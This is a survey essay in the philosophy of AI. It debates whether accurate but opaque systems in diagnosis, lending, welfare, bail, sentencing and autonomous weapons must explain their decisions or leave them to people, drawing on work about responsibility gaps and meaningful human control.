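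Post hoc explanations appear to offer something like a motivating reason. One common method, LIME, builds a simple model that gives the same answer as the original system in a single case, such as a bank's refusal to lend to a particular man. The resulting explanation might be that he would have got the loan with a higher income. But the simple model fits only cases close to his own, and another applicant would get a different one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu regard such an explanation as a rationalisation. It does not reveal how the bank's system reached its decision or show that the decision was right.

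Babic, Cohen and Savulescu model justification on an appeal court. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written judgment are good ones. She does not normally try to discover what really moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor and still favour the police. Similarly, they think people should ask whether there are good moral reasons for the way a system's use is likely to distribute benefits and harms.

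Suppose a system has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would compare his need for the kidney, the transplant's chance of success and his life expectancy with those of the other patients. It might also rule out some considerations, such as his race. Now suppose that Tom is Black and in 57th place, that the first fifty places all belong to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and that the last fifty all belong to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think that result would be very hard to justify, and nobody needs to understand the algorithm to see this.

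They want people, not machines, to write the justifications, because they doubt that a machine can settle which values should take priority. They would not require a justification for every decision. Requiring one for each trade in a financial market would make no sense, but a patient refused a scarce treatment might have a right to one. In cases between these extremes, people could apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal.

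This improves on the appeal to accuracy alone, because it also takes into account whether a system's results are fair. But it relies more on knowledge of the system than Babic, Cohen and Savulescu suggest. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust it, so they conclude that understanding a system is not sufficient for trusting it. They are right, but people could reject this algorithm only because they could see the rule about cars. If the algorithm were a black box, the rule might go unnoticed for years while the hospital gave plausible reasons for each patient's place in the queue.

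The comparison with an appeal court has a similar weakness. The trial judge wrote down her reasons, and they had to support her decision. A black box gives no reasons to review, so the hospital must work out its own reasons for Tom's place and then show that the system's rankings fit them. It can do this for the whole queue by looking for patterns, but doing it for Tom alone is harder.

### Is a diagnosis like a drug?

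The argument relies heavily on the comparison with lithium, which is open to an objection. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts on the brain, but she can tell her patient why he should take it: he has bipolar disorder, and lithium has helped other people who have it. When a black box flags a woman's scan, her doctor lacks knowledge about the patient rather than about a drug. The doctor can't say what in the scan suggests cancer, which the woman is likely to ask.

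Defenders can reply that the doctor can still tell the woman what she needs to know to decide about the biopsy. In the invented screening figures, the machine flagged 109 women, of whom 9 had cancer. The doctor can tell her that about 8 in 100 women with this result have cancer, that a biopsy will show whether she is one of them, and what the biopsy involves. Durán and Jongsma similarly say of treatment that doctors must be able to explain what the options mean for the patient but do not have to explain the algorithm. They add that a patient loses her autonomy when nobody offers her a choice, which can also happen with a transparent system.

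The reply is strongest where another test will soon confirm or correct the machine's result. It is weaker for the women whom the machine clears, since they get no biopsy and nobody will look again until the next screening. It is also weaker for unusual patients. Suppose the woman had surgery last year that left a scar in her breast. She could ask a radiologist whether he had allowed for the scar, but with the black box her doctor can only quote the figure for flagged women in general. The hospital could test the machine separately on women with surgical scars, and a defender of this view should want it to, but it cannot test every combination of features that might make a patient different. Whether the woman has a right to an answer even if it would not improve her treatment is a separate moral question.

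### Conditions for relying on accuracy

The argument holds only if accuracy is measured on the outcome that matters, and the pneumonia models failed this condition. The later study validated its models well by the usual standards, testing them on 4,352 patients who were not in the training data. But the models predicted death under normal care, and the hospitals needed to know who would survive at home. A system that reads mammograms could have a milder form of the same fault. If most of the extra cancers it found were slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the women, its higher sensitivity would lead to more treatment without saving many lives. London therefore asks for trials that measure the effect on patients' health and compare the system with the care they would otherwise get.

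Validation also has to cover the patients the hospital will treat. Asthmatics had a low death rate because hospitals rushed them to intensive care. In a hospital without spare intensive care beds, the model might be wrong even about who would die under normal care. Durán and Jongsma give the real example of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. London would test each system on several sets of patients and specify the conditions under which it becomes inaccurate, much as regulators specify which illnesses a drug is for.

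Opacity makes this harder. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works for patients other than those whose data its developers used. A hospital that does not know what its model relies on has to guess which differences between patients or hospitals will matter, as with the faint scanner mark.

Finally, someone has to keep measuring the system's performance after the hospital starts using it, because using it can change the facts that made it accurate. If the hospital began sending asthmatic patients home because the system predicted they were at low risk, their risk would rise and the prediction would become false. The hospital could easily miss this if it counted only total deaths. About 109 in every 1,000 patients in the pneumonia data died. With the invented figures above, sending the asthmatic patients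 home would raise that to 117, but chance alone often moves such a total by ten in either direction. Deaths among the 50 asthmatic patients would go from 2 to 10, which anyone who counted them separately would notice.

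## The view that people are owed reasons

Suppose a bank has a well-validated machine that predicts loan repayment better than the bank's staff do. The machine correctly rejects a woman who would have fallen behind on her payments. Some philosophers think the bank has still wronged her if nobody can tell her why she was rejected. They would accept the refusal if it came with adequate reasons, and they would object just as much to a loan officer who turned her down and wouldn't explain.

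### The right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people who are denied an explanation for decisions about them to Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom officials arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Her real-world example is from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to score teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain the decision. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure that the officials themselves couldn't explain.

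Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and she accepts that such limits need a strong justification. A right must protect an important interest that many people share and that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably refuse to bear.

The interest here is what she calls "informed self-advocacy". It includes having a say in an institution's rules, planning one's life under them, and getting mistakes put right. These abilities depend on each other. A student has little reason to spend three years qualifying for a profession if a clerical error she cannot correct could keep her out.

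Vredenburgh thinks people's interest in an explanation becomes weighty when an institution gives some people authority over others who cannot realistically avoid it. She does not think every decision about someone else must be explained, so a man who won't lend his neighbour fifty dollars can keep his reasons to himself. Courts and welfare agencies have the relevant kind of authority because they can coerce people, and banks and employers may have it because most people cannot do without credit or work. Such institutions are often secretive and complicated, with or without computers, so her argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque algorithms.

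She then asks whether people could protect themselves with something less than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the test result to file a discrimination complaint. That one piece of evidence was enough for Behm because his father had legal expertise, which few applicants can call on. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. She cannot dispute the employer's reason for using the score until she knows what that reason is.

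Vredenburgh concludes that institutions must tell people the rules that apply to them, the main reasons for those rules, and what generally helps someone satisfy the rules. Institutions do not have to reconstruct how a machine calculated a particular output.

### A refused loan, without and with a reason

In the bank's case, suppose the woman earns $3,000 a month and wants the loan to buy a van. The bank writes only that her application was unsuccessful. She could clear her credit card, ask for a smaller sum, look for a better-paid job or wait a year, but she would be guessing, and each guess could take her months. She doesn't know whether the bank's information about her is correct. She also can't object to the bank's policy, because she doesn't know what it is.

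Now suppose the bank tells her that it does not lend to people whose debt payments exceed 35% of their income, because they fall behind much more often than others. Its records show that she pays $1,260 a month, or 42%. She notices that this includes $300 for a car loan she paid off in the spring. Without it she pays $960, or 32%, and she can send the bank proof.

If she were still paying for the car, the refusal would be correct, but the reason would help her because she would know to pay off the car before applying again. She could also argue with the policy itself, for instance if the bank had assessed her on her winter income when she earns most of her money in summer. On Vredenburgh's view, she would therefore need a reason even from a perfectly accurate machine, because without one she could not plan or argue.

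A bank might worry that applicants who know the rule will cheat, for example by borrowing from a relative to clear a debt for a month. Vredenburgh answers that the bank should tell people what makes borrowers more likely to repay, rather than the signs it uses to predict repayment. People who follow the advice would become better borrowers.

A more serious difficulty is that a black box may contain nothing like a 35% rule. Vredenburgh suggests that engineers build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that it agrees with the black box on new cases. The bank could then use the simpler model to explain the black box's decisions. But suppose the two models agree on 90% of applicants. Someone in the other 10% could cut her debts to 32% as advised, apply again, and be refused again, which the rule could not explain.

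Vredenburgh recognises that simple models can mislead people in this way and help an unfair institution hide what it does. How much inaccuracy she would tolerate depends on the stakes. An institution that imposes serious harms, or withholds things people are entitled to, may use an opaque procedure only if people have a chance to understand how to satisfy its rules. An institution that distributes benefits people compete for can give vaguer explanations, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them.

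### What powerful institutions owe the public

Other philosophers base the duty to give reasons on "public reason", John Rawls's idea that people who exercise political power should justify it in terms that citizens with different moral and religious views could accept. In 2021 Jocelyn Maclure used this idea to argue that the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify any automated decision that affects people's well-being, rights or opportunities.

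Maclure also responds to the argument by London and others that human minds are black boxes too. He thinks this comparison wrongly considers each mind on its own. A judge may not know what moved her, but she has to hear both sides and publish her reasons, and a higher court can overturn her decision. The institution around her makes up for much of what nobody can see in her head. His reply does not require every algorithm to be interpretable, and he thinks institutional safeguards are often more trustworthy than technical ones. But a bank that relies on such safeguards has to build them, and whoever hears an appeal against the machine's decision needs something to examine.

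*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) argues that explanations are owed to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. Lazar is concerned with power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot shape yours. One of his examples is COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret and which informs American decisions about whether to detain people before trial. Previously, influencing bail decisions in many places at once required changing the law. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could do it by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

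Lazar thinks good results do not make such power acceptable, except perhaps when the moral need for it is overwhelming. The people who hold it must have a right to it, keep to publicly known limits, and treat like cases alike. The public must also be able to tell that they are doing so. To support this last requirement, Lazar imagines a state that uses its power well but whose citizens could never find out whether it follows its own rules. He thinks such a state could hardly be legitimate. He argues that citizens who cannot tell whether the state treats them as equals do not have equal standing with those who run it, even if it happens to treat them well.

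This argument would apply to the bank even if the woman had no interest in its reasons. It also means that a private letter to her would not be enough. It is less clear how much the public has to see. Publishing the machine's purpose, the results of independent tests, and error rates for different groups would expose many abuses. It would be less useful for checking that the bank treats like cases alike, because that requires knowing which differences between applicants affected the result.

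### Reasons for the person who makes the decision

A separate argument is that doctors and other professionals need explanations to use machines well. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, point out that a diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and when the system seems opaque.

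Suppose a black box detects 90 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable model detects 85. If doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct warnings and 95% of the interpretable model's, 72 patients get treated when doctors use the black box and about 81 when they use the interpretable model. These figures are invented, but they show how a model with lower measured accuracy could save more lives. Hatherley and colleagues therefore apply London's phrase to his own view, saying that a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a "lethal prejudice".

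The result depends entirely on how doctors behave. If they acted on the same share of both systems' warnings, the black box would help more patients. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban black boxes, and London already asks for trials that measure patients' health, whose results would reflect the effect of doctors ignoring warnings. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. The argument also assumes that a doctor decides whether to act on the machine's warnings, and a hospital manager who accepted it might remove the doctor from that decision instead of removing the black box.

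In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) makes a similar case for high-stakes decisions in general. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the verdict of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answers. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people who had no help (55.5%). When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

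People can also trust a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those using a system with 85% accuracy made worse choices than those using one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help with both problems, since people could check more easily whether the machine was right. He admits that most experiments with existing explanation methods have found little or no benefit, and he blames the methods for not giving people a real understanding of the system. If he is right, his argument supports developing better explanations but is only a weak reason to insist on the ones engineers can supply today.

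Explanations also support contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The woman with the old car loan needed only to see the bank's data, but someone who thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from correct data needs to know its reasoning. Buijsman adds that such challenges improve decisions over time, because a fault that one person exposes has probably affected others.

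Buijsman doesn't want a strict requirement to explain every system, because it would rule out black boxes for high-stakes decisions. He would use them for tasks that leave a person able to explain the final decision without mentioning the machine. One experimental system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests, and doctors then diagnose the patient from the test results. A health insurer uses a machine to approve straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without its help. Anyone whose claim fails can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it.

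The bank could copy the insurer by automating approvals and leaving refusals to its staff. This would cost more if the machine approved few applicants. It also would not work where one person's approval means another's refusal. A hospital that automatically gave a kidney to one patient would be refusing it to everyone else in the queue, and no human would have considered their cases.

### Explaining the policy instead of the decision

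Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They think popular versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to secure what people want from explanations. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. They also see no good reason to require more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. For instance, a government that sets a speed limit using accident statistics does not owe each driver a personal explanation of why the limit applies to her.

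On this approach, an institution could explain its policy and show that it had validated the machine, without explaining individual outputs. Vredenburgh would accept part of this, since she too asks for the rules rather than the history of a single output. One of her examples is an Australian government system for finding people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread people's yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debts without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

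They could do this because they had learned the rule. If the government had published only an error rate, a fruit picker would have known that some notices were wrong, but not whether hers was. Explaining the policy is therefore a good substitute for explaining the decision only when the policy includes a rule people can apply to themselves.

### Explanations that people cannot use

Even a true explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. A full description of a large model's calculation would mean nothing to a loan applicant, while a version simple enough for her to follow might be false. Giving everyone a personal explanation could solve this, but Vredenburgh thinks it would cost institutions too much.

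Vredenburgh proposes instead that people have free access to experts. When Indiana piloted automated welfare decisions, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask what this meant. Previously, a caseworker could have told them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh thinks an expert could do this, and could also notice when many clients had the same problem.

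A caseworker who knows the rules can help people understand a decision, but she cannot explain a calculation that nobody understands. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the kind of explanation people want is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) find a related problem in human decisions. People sometimes have to discover the right criteria while deciding, as a school might when it interviews candidates for head teacher. If the school had to give explanations that were both reliable and open to checking, it might have to ignore considerations it could not state in advance, and so choose worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, but they think legality, fairness or trust can require detailed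 explanations in particular cases. Kim and Routledge had earlier used trust to defend such a right in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2021).

### Diagnosis, loans, benefits and bail

Patients may prefer a better diagnosis to a better explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. The jurors were less likely to put explanations ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. This preference makes sense for a diagnosis. The patient and the hospital both want the right answer, and the patient could not have changed her scan result by following a rule. If another test will soon check the result, she loses little by not having the machine's reasons.

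*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, adds that patients already consent to treatment for illnesses of unknown cause and accept diagnoses that doctors reach by excluding the alternatives. The second comparison is imperfect, since a doctor can list what she has excluded. The review defends black boxes only as decision support and finds the case against letting them act alone compelling.

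The appeal to preference fails for loans. A bank's accuracy mainly protects the bank. Better predictions might lower interest rates for people who get loans, but they don't help the applicant the bank refuses. She can also use a simple rule about debt and income without expert help, so the objection that explanations are useless is weak unless the black box is too irregular to summarize accurately. Her claim to an explanation is weaker if other banks use different models, because one unexplained refusal then does less damage to her plans.

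A welfare claimant usually cannot go to another provider. The law also sets the conditions for receiving benefits, so an agency that refuses her should be able to tell her which condition she failed to meet. It can do this by giving her the rule and the facts it applied, with a caseworker's help if necessary. Citing the system's overall accuracy is not enough, because she is entitled to the benefit if she meets the conditions, however well the system treats other people.

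The replies are weakest for bail. A biopsy usually reveals a false alarm on a mammogram, but if a court detains a man because a program predicts he will flee, nobody will find out whether he would have come back for his trial. His only chance to correct a mistake is to argue against the prediction before the court acts on it, which he cannot do without knowing its basis. He cannot choose another court, and the program's accuracy benefits the public more than him. If the judge says that the program is right about 80 defendants in 100, the man can reply that he is one of the other 20, but he cannot show it without the reasons for the prediction.

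## The view that some decisions must stay with people

Some people think certain decisions must stay with people, however accurate a machine is. Suppose a machine predicts reoffending better than any judge, gives clear reasons, and sentences a burglar to three years in prison. They would still object because no person sentenced him. They give three main reasons. The first is that someone must answer for the sentence if it is wrong. The second is that choosing a punishment means weighing mercy against public safety, and people should make such value judgements. The third is that respect requires another person to consider a man's case before he loses his freedom.

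These grounds support different rules. A state could make someone answerable by naming an official who takes responsibility for all the machine's sentences without reviewing any of them. It could keep the value judgement with people by having the legislature decide in advance how much each factor counts. Only respect seems to require that a person look at this burglar's case.

### Which decisions need reasons

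In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that people who demand explicable AI should instead demand explanations for particular decisions. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, because she has hurt someone, but he doesn't mind if she shrugs when asked why she suddenly started dancing. It would be odd to require children to be "explicable" in general. Similarly, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine refused it, while a move in the board game Go needs none from either.

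Robbins thinks explanations are meant to give the person using a system control over its decisions, so that she can accept, challenge or overrule them. She can do this only if she knows the considerations behind the particular decision, and the system's good record is no substitute. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept the surgeon's reputation as an explanation. A judge can accept a police officer's "high-risk" label if the officer's reason is that the prisoner threatened to do more harm once free, but should reject it if the reason is that the prisoner is dark-skinned and looks menacing. The judge would need to know if a machine had used that second reason.

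This creates a dilemma for a bank that wants an opaque model to explain its loan decisions. An explanation is useful only if a loan officer can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. If the bank already knows which reasons are acceptable, such as a low ratio of debt to savings, engineers can write them into an ordinary program that anyone can read, and the bank doesn't need the opaque model. If the bank doesn't know, the officer can't use the explanation to judge whether the decision was acceptable. Robbins imagines a machine that explains every brushstroke in a modern painting. Nobody agrees on what justifies a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanation to reject one.

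He accepts that an unfamiliar reason might lead to a discovery. If a diagnostic system cited the exact colour of a patient's eyes, doctors could test whether eye colour indicates the disease. Until they had, the explanation would not justify the diagnosis. If the tests confirmed the link, they could add eye colour to an ordinary program.

Robbins therefore sorts decisions by whether they need reasons. He would let an opaque model flag suspicious card payments, because the customer can confirm them, or suspicious moles, because a biopsy follows. He would also let one monitor emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In the figures he cites, such a program was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He says it cannot cause harm, since at worst it misses an arrest that the operator would have missed anyway. But it could cause harm, as he partly concedes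 in a footnote, because operators may stop looking for arrests that the program doesn't flag.

He would keep opaque models out of decisions about loans and criminal sentences but still allow automation that follows rules people wrote. His argument therefore rules out one kind of machine for these decisions, but it does not reserve them for people.

The dilemma also has a gap, because people can recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. Nobody in the pneumonia project needed such a list to see that a history of asthma was no reason to send a patient home. A bank might also know which factors are acceptable but not how much weight each deserves, and it could let a model learn the weights from past loans if the result was simple enough to read. These replies support interpretable models more than black boxes, because an officer can reject a bad reason only if the explanation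 shows the model's actual reason.

### Outputs that people can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, also distinguishes outputs that people can check from outputs that they cannot. Anyone can look at a picture to check whether it contains a cat, and a doctor can check a suspicious mole with a biopsy. In a game, the result can show that a move was good. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked strange or bad to human observers until the rest of the game showed how strong it was.

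No such check exists when a hiring program calls someone a "good candidate". The person hired may do well even though another applicant would have done better, and hiring committees reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. Robbins puts generated text in the same group. People can check its factual claims, but there is no correct text to compare it with.

He thinks explanations of checkable outputs have no ethical value, because the biopsy already gives the doctor control over the diagnosis. They may still interest researchers who want to learn what cancer looks like. A true explanation would be valuable for an unchecked judgement about a job candidate, because people need to assess the considerations behind it. But he doubts that post hoc methods can supply one. They use familiar terms such as income or address to translate patterns that no person can put into words, and nobody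 can check the translation without understanding the original patterns. He compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He advises against using black boxes wherever people need to understand the reasons.

The distinction is useful, but an output is safe to leave unexplained only if someone will check it while the check can still change what happens. As with cleared mammograms and refused bail, a mistake may come to light too late or never, and no later event can prove that three years was the right punishment for a burglary. Investigators may establish that a weapon killed a civilian, but only after the attack, when it is too late to save him.

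### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument about answerability its best-known form. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible under its usual ideas of responsibility.

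In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to an autonomous weapon that commits what would normally be a war crime. The programmers designed it to make its own choices, so they did not choose this one. The commanding officer ordered its use but did not pick the target. Punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

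Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This would give victims' families someone to hold responsible, and a general who had accepted it might be slower to deploy the weapon. But if she had taken every reasonable precaution, punishing her for a massacre would still mean punishing someone who neither intended nor foresaw it.

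How much the responsibility gap matters depends on why people need someone to be responsible. A patient whose cancer was missed needs treatment and compensation, and she may want the hospital to change its practice. None of this requires a culprit, and the law can make the hospital pay without proving that anyone was at fault. Radiologists also miss cancers without being to blame. The argument that a person must answer for the decision is therefore weak for diagnosis. It is stronger for sentencing, because a prisoner needs someone with the authority to reconsider his case, though an appeal judge could do this after a machine had passed sentence. It is strongest for lethal force, where a court may be unable to convict anyone fairly for a crime.

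### Control without approving each case

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the phrase had no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give one with two necessary conditions. They adapt these conditions from a theory of free will in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is her own.

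One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if a commander wanted to spare children, the weapon would have to hold its fire when children entered the target area. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. They describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified pictures correctly as long as the wolves stood in snow, but it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

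The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame her for its effects. She does not have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

Neither condition requires someone to approve each attack, although other writers on autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist on this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018 that existing robots would fail both conditions in a complicated battle, because the robots could not distinguish civilians from fighters well enough and commanders could not be expected to grasp all the robots' limits. They allowed that later weapons could meet both conditions if armies restricted them to suitable operations.

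Their account also shows how a responsibility gap can arise among careful people. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use, so nobody can prevent the harm.

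These conditions could allow a machine in the hospital to read scans alone. Suppose the head of radiology knows that the machine does badly on scans of women with surgical scars, sends those scans to a radiologist, and accepts that she must answer for the machine's failures. She might have meaningful control over thousands of diagnoses without seeing the scans. If so, the need for an answerable person justifies putting someone in charge of the machine, but doesn't justify requiring a doctor to make each diagnosis.

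The account doesn't show whether a decision is morally good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control over it, and that control is part of why she is guilty. The account also doesn't settle whose reasons a system should track. A legislature, a judge and a victim may want different things from a sentence, and someone must decide whose reasons the system should follow before engineers can design it.

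### A person to take the blame

Many institutions take a simpler approach and put a person alongside the machine. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue that the person's presence is not enough for control, because they may lack the information to make a rational choice or may have no influence over the part of the system that matters. The paper's authors prefer to let the operator take over or hand back particular functions as conditions change.

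Having a powerless human overseer can be worse than having none. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in highly automated systems and found that people may blame someone who had limited control over the machine. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. The description fits the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

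Nevada's plan for disputed unemployment benefits carries a similar risk. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state wanted software to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a decision. A human referee would then review the recommendation and sign it, or revise it if she disagreed, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. She is formally a human in the loop. But if the five minutes include her review, she has little time to find a mistake, and only disagreement leads to an investigation. Her signature would still make her the obvious person to blame for a wrongful refusal. (Whether overseers in general catch errors is a separate, factual question.)

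*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much choice overseers need in order to feel responsible. Its 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. In each situation, software offered some participants six actions and restricted others to four, two or one. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did.

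People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. In the first nine situations, the one-action group also made the best decisions, while cutting the options to four or two brought no significant improvement. The drone was therefore safest when its overseer could only accept or refuse a single action, and participants refused in fewer than 2% of decisions. It is less clear whether they shifted responsibility to the AI, because the abstract reports no change but the results section reports a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

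The participants were not professional overseers, and nothing real was at stake. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. But the feeling matters for the tracing condition, which fails if the person in charge doesn't realise that she will have to answer for the outcome. An overseer might also feel responsible for a decision that the software had effectively made, if a designer gave her one sensible action and one useless one to choose from. Faas and colleagues reject such "pseudo-choices" because they provide neither effective oversight nor a fair basis for blame.

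### Decisions that contain value judgements

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines would improve on it. They think this argument overlooks the emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser go further in the case of autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a set of rules, and that even a machine that did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's as flawed, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

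A machine's motives seem less important than the limits of rules. A civilian has far more reason to care whether a weapon can recognise an unusual situation than why it spared him. Writing rules for such situations is difficult because people may not know which moral considerations matter until they see the case.

This difficulty is small in diagnosis once a hospital has decided how many false alarms to accept. Ranking treatments involves more value judgements, and some of them are hidden.

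A legislature can set out in advance how much a burglar's record or the value of the stolen goods should count, but it cannot list every circumstance that might call for mercy. If the burglar broke into a pharmacy during a flood to get insulin for a neighbour, a judge could see that this mattered even if no rule mentioned it. A machine might treat the case as an ordinary pharmacy burglary. The argument from value judgements is therefore strong for sentencing, although it would allow a machine to handle minor offences with fixed penalties.

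Commanders must judge whether the military gain from an attack justifies the expected harm to civilians. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a warship far from other vessels can make that judgement before launch. If she sends it into a city for a week, the facts will change after she has decided, so she cannot make the judgement in advance. The argument against ceding the decision to kill is therefore much stronger in the city.

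### Being judged by a person

The argument from respect would apply even if machines made every value judgement well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the Holy See, among others, considers it wrong in itself to let a machine control whether someone lives or dies. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that autonomous weapons either fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers or convey disrespect.

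A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in this way. An artillery crew may fire at a point on a map without knowing anything about the soldiers there. If respect requires someone to consider each victim individually, the crew also fails to show it. An opponent of autonomous weapons could answer that a person at least decided to fire at that place and time. But someone also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the two cases differ only in degree. Respect gives a weaker argument against machines that kill than answerability or the need to judge a changing situation, although it seems strongest at first.

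This view is more persuasive in sentencing. A sentence is partly an act of condemnation, in which a judge tells the offender on the community's behalf that he has done wrong. Before the judge passes sentence, the offender can speak to someone who can understand what prison would mean to him. A machine could choose the same number of years, but it is doubtful that it could condemn him. Still, a judge who spends three minutes on a case may show the offender little respect, and an offender who expects prejudice might prefer the machine. If a hearing before a human judge is for the offender's benefit, there seems to be little reason to stop him from waiving it.

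Diagnosing a patient doesn't involve judging her. She may want a doctor to tell her that she has cancer and to stay while she takes it in, but the doctor can do this after a machine has read the scan.

### Rule by algorithm and the right to a human decision

In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher warned of "algocracy", in which public institutions rely on algorithms that leave citizens little chance to take part in decisions or understand them. He modelled his argument on an older one about rule by experts. If only good results mattered, citizens should give power to whoever knows most. Many people reject rule by experts because they think a legitimate government must also let citizens participate. Danaher thought resisting the algorithms would sacrifice too many of their benefits, and he doubted that people could be helped to keep up with them.

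His concern hardly applies to a hospital that uses a system to read scans, but it does apply to sentencing if one system replaces hundreds of judges whom citizens can watch and criticise. Having a judge sign each sentence would do little to solve the problem if she understood the system no better than the public did. Citizens would gain more from a say in whether the courts adopt the system and what it should be designed to achieve.

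Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether people should have a legal right to a human decision when the state grants them a benefit or coerces them. He examines four possible justifications:

- People might make more accurate decisions across the whole population.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and in the exchange of reasons.
- The state should treat people as individuals and reason properly about them.
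- Machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power.

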